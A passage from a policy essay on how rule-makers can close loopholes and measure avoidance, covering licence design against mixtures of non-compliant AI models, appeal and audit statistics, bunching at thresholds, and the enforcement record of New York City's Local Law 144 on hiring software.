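The regulator can't design a licence that attracts the mixture but keeps out both A and B. Suppose the entry fee is €100,000. To keep A and B out, the regulator must make sure that neither can expect to earn more than €100,000 under any licence. The mixture's expected earnings under a licence are the average of A's and B's, so they can't exceed €100,000 either.

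The general result is that a regulator can perfectly separate compliant from non-compliant providers only if every random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant, apart from a technical condition about borderline cases. A minimum average score meets this requirement, because mixing models that score below the minimum can't produce an average above it. Rules about the worst-performing group often don't meet it. Most checklists that a provider fails by missing any item don't either, because two models may miss different items. A checklist that a provider fails only by missing every item would meet the requirement if each item met it individually, but a provider could then pass by satisfying just one item.

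In a simulation, Singh and colleagues banned three patterns of test results. In each pattern, two outcomes occurred 35% of the time each and a third occurred 30% of the time, with a different outcome at 30% in each pattern. A provider that chose among the banned patterns at random produced each outcome a third of the time. A regulator that checked for each banned pattern separately found no match and granted a licence. When the regulator also tested for mixtures of the patterns, the provider had no reason to enter.

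The mixture of A and B really does meet the 80% standard if the regulator cares about how many men and women the software wrongly rejects, but it is a loophole if the regulator wants a single model that treats each applicant reliably. The drafter should decide which harm the rule is meant to prevent before writing the test.

Both remedies Singh and colleagues suggest have drawbacks. The regulator can treat all mixtures of non-compliant models as non-compliant, but this would also exclude a single model that was 82.5% accurate for each group, because its results would look the same. Or it can replace the worst-group test with a weighted average, which randomising would not help models pass. With equal weights, however, A and B would each average 82.5% and pass an 80% threshold without mixing. The rule would then no longer protect the group that does worst, so the drafter would have to raise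 the threshold or change the weights.

The theorem also assumes that providers know their own models well and enter only when they expect a profit. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues compared two models that classified photographs of birds. The compliant model earned the maximum licence value of 250, while the other, which tended to rely on the background of the picture, couldn't recover a fee of 15. But the regulator had built its banned set from a model with that same flaw, mixed with random guesses. A real regulator would rarely know so precisely what a bad model looks like.

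### Let officials update the rule

Someone will eventually find a gap that none of these remedies covers, and a legislature may take years to close it. Section 5326 of the U.S. Code gives the Treasury Secretary a limited power to act sooner. The Secretary can order banks or other businesses in a particular area to keep extra records and report transactions above a chosen amount, if there are reasonable grounds to think this is necessary to prevent evasion. For example, if deposits of $8,000 suddenly became common in one city, the Secretary could require reports of them there without burdening shopkeepers in the rest of the country.

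Officials with delegated power can act too slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a year to replace the interconnect threshold that Nvidia had designed around. Officials may also loosen a rule under pressure from industry, and frequent changes make it harder for harmless companies to plan. A drafter can limit these problems by requiring officials to publish their evidence and by making emergency changes expire unless renewed. Bommasani and colleagues add that clearly stating a policy's intended outcome can guide the choice of threshold. Such a statement would also help outsiders judge whether a later change served that outcome.

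### The objection that uncertainty returns

Several of these remedies give up some of the clarity that makes a proxy useful. A police force can't be sure how many seconds make a delay significant, and a shopkeeper may not know that a run of $9,000 deposits looks like a crime. Kaplow's argument for clear rules then counts against these remedies, and cautious companies may drop harmless products to avoid breaking the rules.

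Supporters can reply that most cases are still clear. Article 3(42) covers instant identification at the door of a concert, but not a search of the footage the next day. Only the delays in between are uncertain. Not knowing the exact limit also gives companies a reason to stay well away from it, which is useful if those near the limit are mostly trying to evade the rule.

That last condition often fails. The structuring law led to so many bad seizures partly because cash businesses with legal income naturally make deposits below $10,000. Before adding an anti-avoidance clause, a drafter should sample the cases just outside the existing rule to see how many are harmless. If most are, asking for evidence or combining proxies will probably do less damage than the clause.

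Regulators can also reduce uncertainty by publishing examples, as the European Commission does. Examples may become safe harbours, and Morse's work suggests that companies will shift their conduct towards them, so they should describe clearly harmless cases rather than the limit of what the rule allows. Another option is to reserve severe penalties for people who clearly meant to evade the rule and require everyone else only to change their future conduct. A harmless company that misjudged the rule would then have to pay for a redesign but not a fine.

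These replies work better for a court or regulator than for an automated safeguard. A classifier has to decide within seconds, so it can't question users about their purpose, and users who get no explanation can't learn what is allowed. An AI developer is therefore usually better off using tests of effect and evidence that software can check, and considering purpose only in the few cases serious enough for human review.

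## Checking the rule once it is in use

Many of the numbers behind these remedies, such as how many companies will switch to an exemption, are guesses until the rule is in force. The rule-maker can then replace some of them with measurements if someone has kept the right records from the first day. A few records have to start before the rule exists, because otherwise nobody can tell whether companies changed their conduct to fit an exemption.

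### What to record

Four measures are worth recording from the start: flags, successful rebuttals, the share of cases in which each exemption is claimed, and the harm found among exempt cases. The result for each measure has at least two plausible explanations.

| Pattern | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few flags | Harmful conduct is rare | People avoid the rule, or the detector is blind to what they do |
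| Few successful rebuttals | Most flags are right | Rebutting a flag is slow, expensive or hard to understand |
| Many cases claim an exemption | Harmless people are using it as intended | Harmful parties have switched |
| Little harm found among exempt cases | The exemption is safe | Nobody has looked |

When flags are rare, the rule-maker can check whether the detector is missing harmful cases by testing it on known ones. If it catches 95 out of 100, missed cases probably don't explain the low count, although real wrongdoers may disguise their requests better than the testers did. It is harder to rule out that people are avoiding the detector, and the best evidence is what people who used to be flagged are doing now. A fall in flags after a developer changes its own classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards, is even weaker evidence about behaviour, because the developer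 has changed what gets flagged.

Suppose a safeguard flags 1,000 users, 50 of them appeal and 40 succeed. The developer could report that appeals overturned only 4% of flags, and a critic could report that 80% of appeals succeeded. Neither figure is the share of flags that were wrong. If every appeal was decided correctly, 40 of the appealed flags were wrong and ten were right, but nobody knows how many of the other 950 were wrong. The developer could estimate that number by reviewing a random sample of the users who didn't appeal.

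When a rule flags and blocks an action, nobody sees what would have happened, so it is harder to tell whether blocking it was right. If the possible harm is small, the rule-maker can let a random 1% of flagged cases through and watch the results. That would be reckless for requests about biological weapons, so experts have to judge those blocked requests instead.

The share of cases in which people claim an exemption can be measured only if they have to report claiming it. This is a practical reason to keep registration under Article 6(3) of the AI Act.

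### Auditing a random sample of exempt cases

Complaints are a poor guide to harm among exempt cases, because victims may not know that software was involved. Auditors can avoid this problem by picking cases at random from the full list of exempt ones and investigating each case they pick, whether or not anybody has complained.

Suppose the auditor examines 300 cases and finds no harm. If 1% of exempt cases were harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be

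0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

so a rate of 1% or more would be surprising. More generally, if n cases contain no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an audit of 300 exempt decisions finds no harmful ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful decisions is about 1%. The true rate may be zero, but the audit can't establish that. If companies make 200,000 exempt decisions a year, a rate of 1% would mean 2,000 harmful ones. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases, again with no harmful ones found.

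When harm is common, a much smaller audit is enough. In the earlier example of software that sorts job applications, 930 systems were exempt and 630 of those were harmful. An auditor who examined 30 of the exempt systems would expect to find about 20 harmful ones.

An audit of this size gives the rule-maker almost no information when harm is very rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of containing any harmful ones. For rare catastrophic harms, the auditor's time is better spent testing the safeguard with planted cases.

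The bound also assumes that auditors recognise harm when they see it. An auditor who misses half the harmful cases can conclude only that the rate is probably below 2%. The company must not choose the sample, because it would have an incentive to offer its best cases.

### Looking for clusters beside the line

If a rule uses a numerical threshold, avoidance may be visible in the data. Companies that change their conduct just enough to qualify for lighter treatment will cluster just on the qualifying side of the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching.

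Ito and Sallee used bunching to study Japanese fuel-economy rules in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2014). Japan sets a laxer target for heavier cars, and the target falls in steps. Until the end of the 2000s, a car just under 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while one at 1,520 had a target of 10.5. A manufacturer must meet an average target across the cars it sells, so adding 20 kilograms to a 1,500-kilogram model could make compliance easier, even though the car would burn more fuel.

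Ito and Sallee had data on all new vehicles sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They grouped these into 10-kilogram weight bands and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each band, leaving out the bands that began at a threshold. The curve estimated how many vehicles each band would have contained if the thresholds had given manufacturers no reason to add weight. The extra vehicles at a threshold would otherwise have been lighter, so Ito and Sallee then raised the curve among lighter vehicles until its total matched the actual total.

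They found 3.75 times as many vehicles at 1,520 kilograms as the curve predicted, or about 285 more. They estimate that manufacturers made about 10% of vehicles heavier in response to the policy, by 110 kilograms on average. This estimate may be too low, because they assumed that no vehicle moved up by more than one step.

A cluster can have an innocent cause, such as a standard part that brings many cars to the same weight. The best evidence against such a cause here is that when Japan introduced new thresholds in 2009, the old clusters disappeared and new ones formed at the new thresholds.

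Heavier cars are more dangerous to people outside them, and Ito and Sallee also roughly estimate this harm to other road users at $1 billion a year. This estimate is less secure than the evidence of bunching, because they counted each version of a car once, however many were sold, and then applied the 10% figure to all five million cars sold in a year.

The method needs many cases on both sides of the line, so it is hard to apply to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a smooth curve predicts two models in the band just below the threshold and a regulator finds five. Chance alone would produce five or more about one time in 19. Developers below the line also have less reason to publish their figures. The AI Omnibus's limit of 750 employees is a better candidate, because there are far more companies than large models.

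A test for bunching also misses anyone who moves far from the threshold, and any company that qualifies for an exemption by rewriting a product description. Finding no cluster therefore rules out only one kind of avoidance.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how hard it can be to evaluate a rule when nobody knows whom it covers. The law restricts automated employment decision tools, software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

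The law effectively presumes that an unaudited tool is unsafe. But it sets no minimum audit result, so an employer can lift the restriction by publishing an audit, even one that shows a large gap between men and women. Other discrimination laws still apply to the tool.

Whether the law covers a tool depends on how far the tool replaces human discretion. It must "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the city's rules limit this to three situations:

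- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Suppose an employer bases 60% of its decision on a software score and 40% on an interview. The score counts for more than the interview, so the second condition applies and the employer needs an audit. If the employer changes both weights to 50%, the tool probably falls outside the definition. This change takes almost no effort, and if interviewers give nearly everyone similar marks, the score will still decide who gets the job.

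An outsider can't see these weights. Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024) that two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. A job applicant couldn't tell which.

### What 391 employers had posted

Wright and colleagues tested whether an applicant could find the audit report and the notice telling candidates about the tool. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices. Only 11 had posted both.

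No audit could be found for about 95% of employers. Some may have been breaking the law, but others may have used no such tool, decided that their tool was outside the definition, or posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't.

The share of covered employers that had posted an audit could be anywhere from about 5% to 100%. Of the 391 employers, 267 had openings in the city, and 14 of these had posted audits. The share is 100% if only those 14 were using covered tools, and about 5% if all 267 were.

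Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but nobody outside the companies could check. One employer said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law had changed that employer's conduct, but a count of posted audits would not distinguish it from an employer that ignored the law.

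Most of the employers in the study hire graduates of Cornell University, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The published audits are also a poor guide to how biased the tools are. American officials often use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate deserves investigation if it is below 80% of the comparison group's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below that level. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fail the test. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish. At the maximum fine of $1,500 a day for one violation, not publishing would cost $547,500 a year,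 and Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case could cost much more.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review concluding that the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was ineffective.

The department relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. It had not checked whether its intake system, including the city's 311 telephone line, was picking up complaints about the law, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of them never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt describe one call in which the caller was told to complain to the employer that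 had supposedly broken the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including problems with the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. Fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law, because one company may account for several potential violations and nobody had confirmed them. Still, the difference suggests that the department's reviews missed a great deal. Neither review covered employers that had published no audit.

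The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, since the department had few ways to detect non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, consult the city's technical experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

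Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. But the Comptroller's review, as Timko and Schmidt describe it, found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempts it.

Enforcement may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner who is focusing early on algorithmic decisions, and the mayor has expanded its budget, staff and technical capabilities. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

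The department already has a method for interpreting suspiciously low numbers, which it uses to enforce a different law. National Law Review's *NYC Employers* (2026) explains that the department compares the share of a company's employees who take paid sick leave with the usual rate in the industry. It treats a low rate as evidence that the company is discouraging leave, but looks for other evidence before bringing a charge. The other evidence matters because a low rate can occur by chance. If a company has five employees who each have an even chance of taking leave in a given year, nobody will take any in about one year out of 32.

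The city could similarly estimate how many employers in an industry use hiring software, perhaps from vendors' sales records, and compare this with the number of posted audits. A large gap would show investigators where to look, but it wouldn't prove that any particular employer had broken the law.

### Deciding what to change

A rule-maker with these measurements can take the following steps. The order matters because an error at an early step makes later results unreliable.

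1. **Set the tests in advance.** Before the rule starts, write down which results would lead to a change. Otherwise supporters can read few flags as success, and critics can read the same number as failure.
2. **Check that violations are visible.** Submit planted cases and test complaints. If many disappear, repair detection before changing the rule's wording.
3. **Audit each exemption.** Tighten it if the harm it lets through outweighs what it saves harmless people. If hardly any harmless people use it, repeal it.
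4. **Divide flagged cases into recognisable groups.** Narrow the proxy to leave out any group in which the probability of harm is below C / (C + H), the threshold for restricting a case.
5. **Compare flagged cases with similar unflagged ones.** If the two are about equally likely to be harmful, the proxy adds no information, so replace or repeal it.
6. **Try the change on a sample.** Run the old and new versions on the same cases, and count both the harmless people spared and the harmful cases missed.

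The fifth step needs large samples. If an auditor finds six harmful cases among 300 flagged ones and three among 300 unflagged ones, chance could easily explain the difference. It would be premature to repeal the proxy or declare it a success on that evidence.

For Local Law 144, the procedure stops at the second step. Three-quarters of test calls were misdirected and there is no list of employers that use hiring software, so the low numbers of complaints and posted audits can't justify either tightening the law or repealing it. The city could first require every employer that uses such software to file a short statement naming the tool and, if the employer claims the tool falls outside the law's definition, stating how much weight it gives the tool's score. This would somewhat burden employers with harmless tools, but the department could then audit 300 of the claims at random, which would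 take far fewer staff than investigating every employer.

If many of the supposedly minor scores turned out to decide who was hired, the city should replace the test based on weights. Connecticut uses a broader definition in a law that takes effect in October 2027. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, it covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, so reducing a score's weight from 60% to 50% would probably not be enough to avoid the law. However, Connecticut requires employers only to notify people about a tool, not to audit it for bias.

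If audited tools proved just as biased as unaudited ones, a broader definition would extend the paperwork to more tools without reducing bias. The city would then do better to require a minimum audit result, or to drop the audit and act against discrimination directly. Illinois has taken the direct approach since January 2026, when it became a civil rights violation there to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect.
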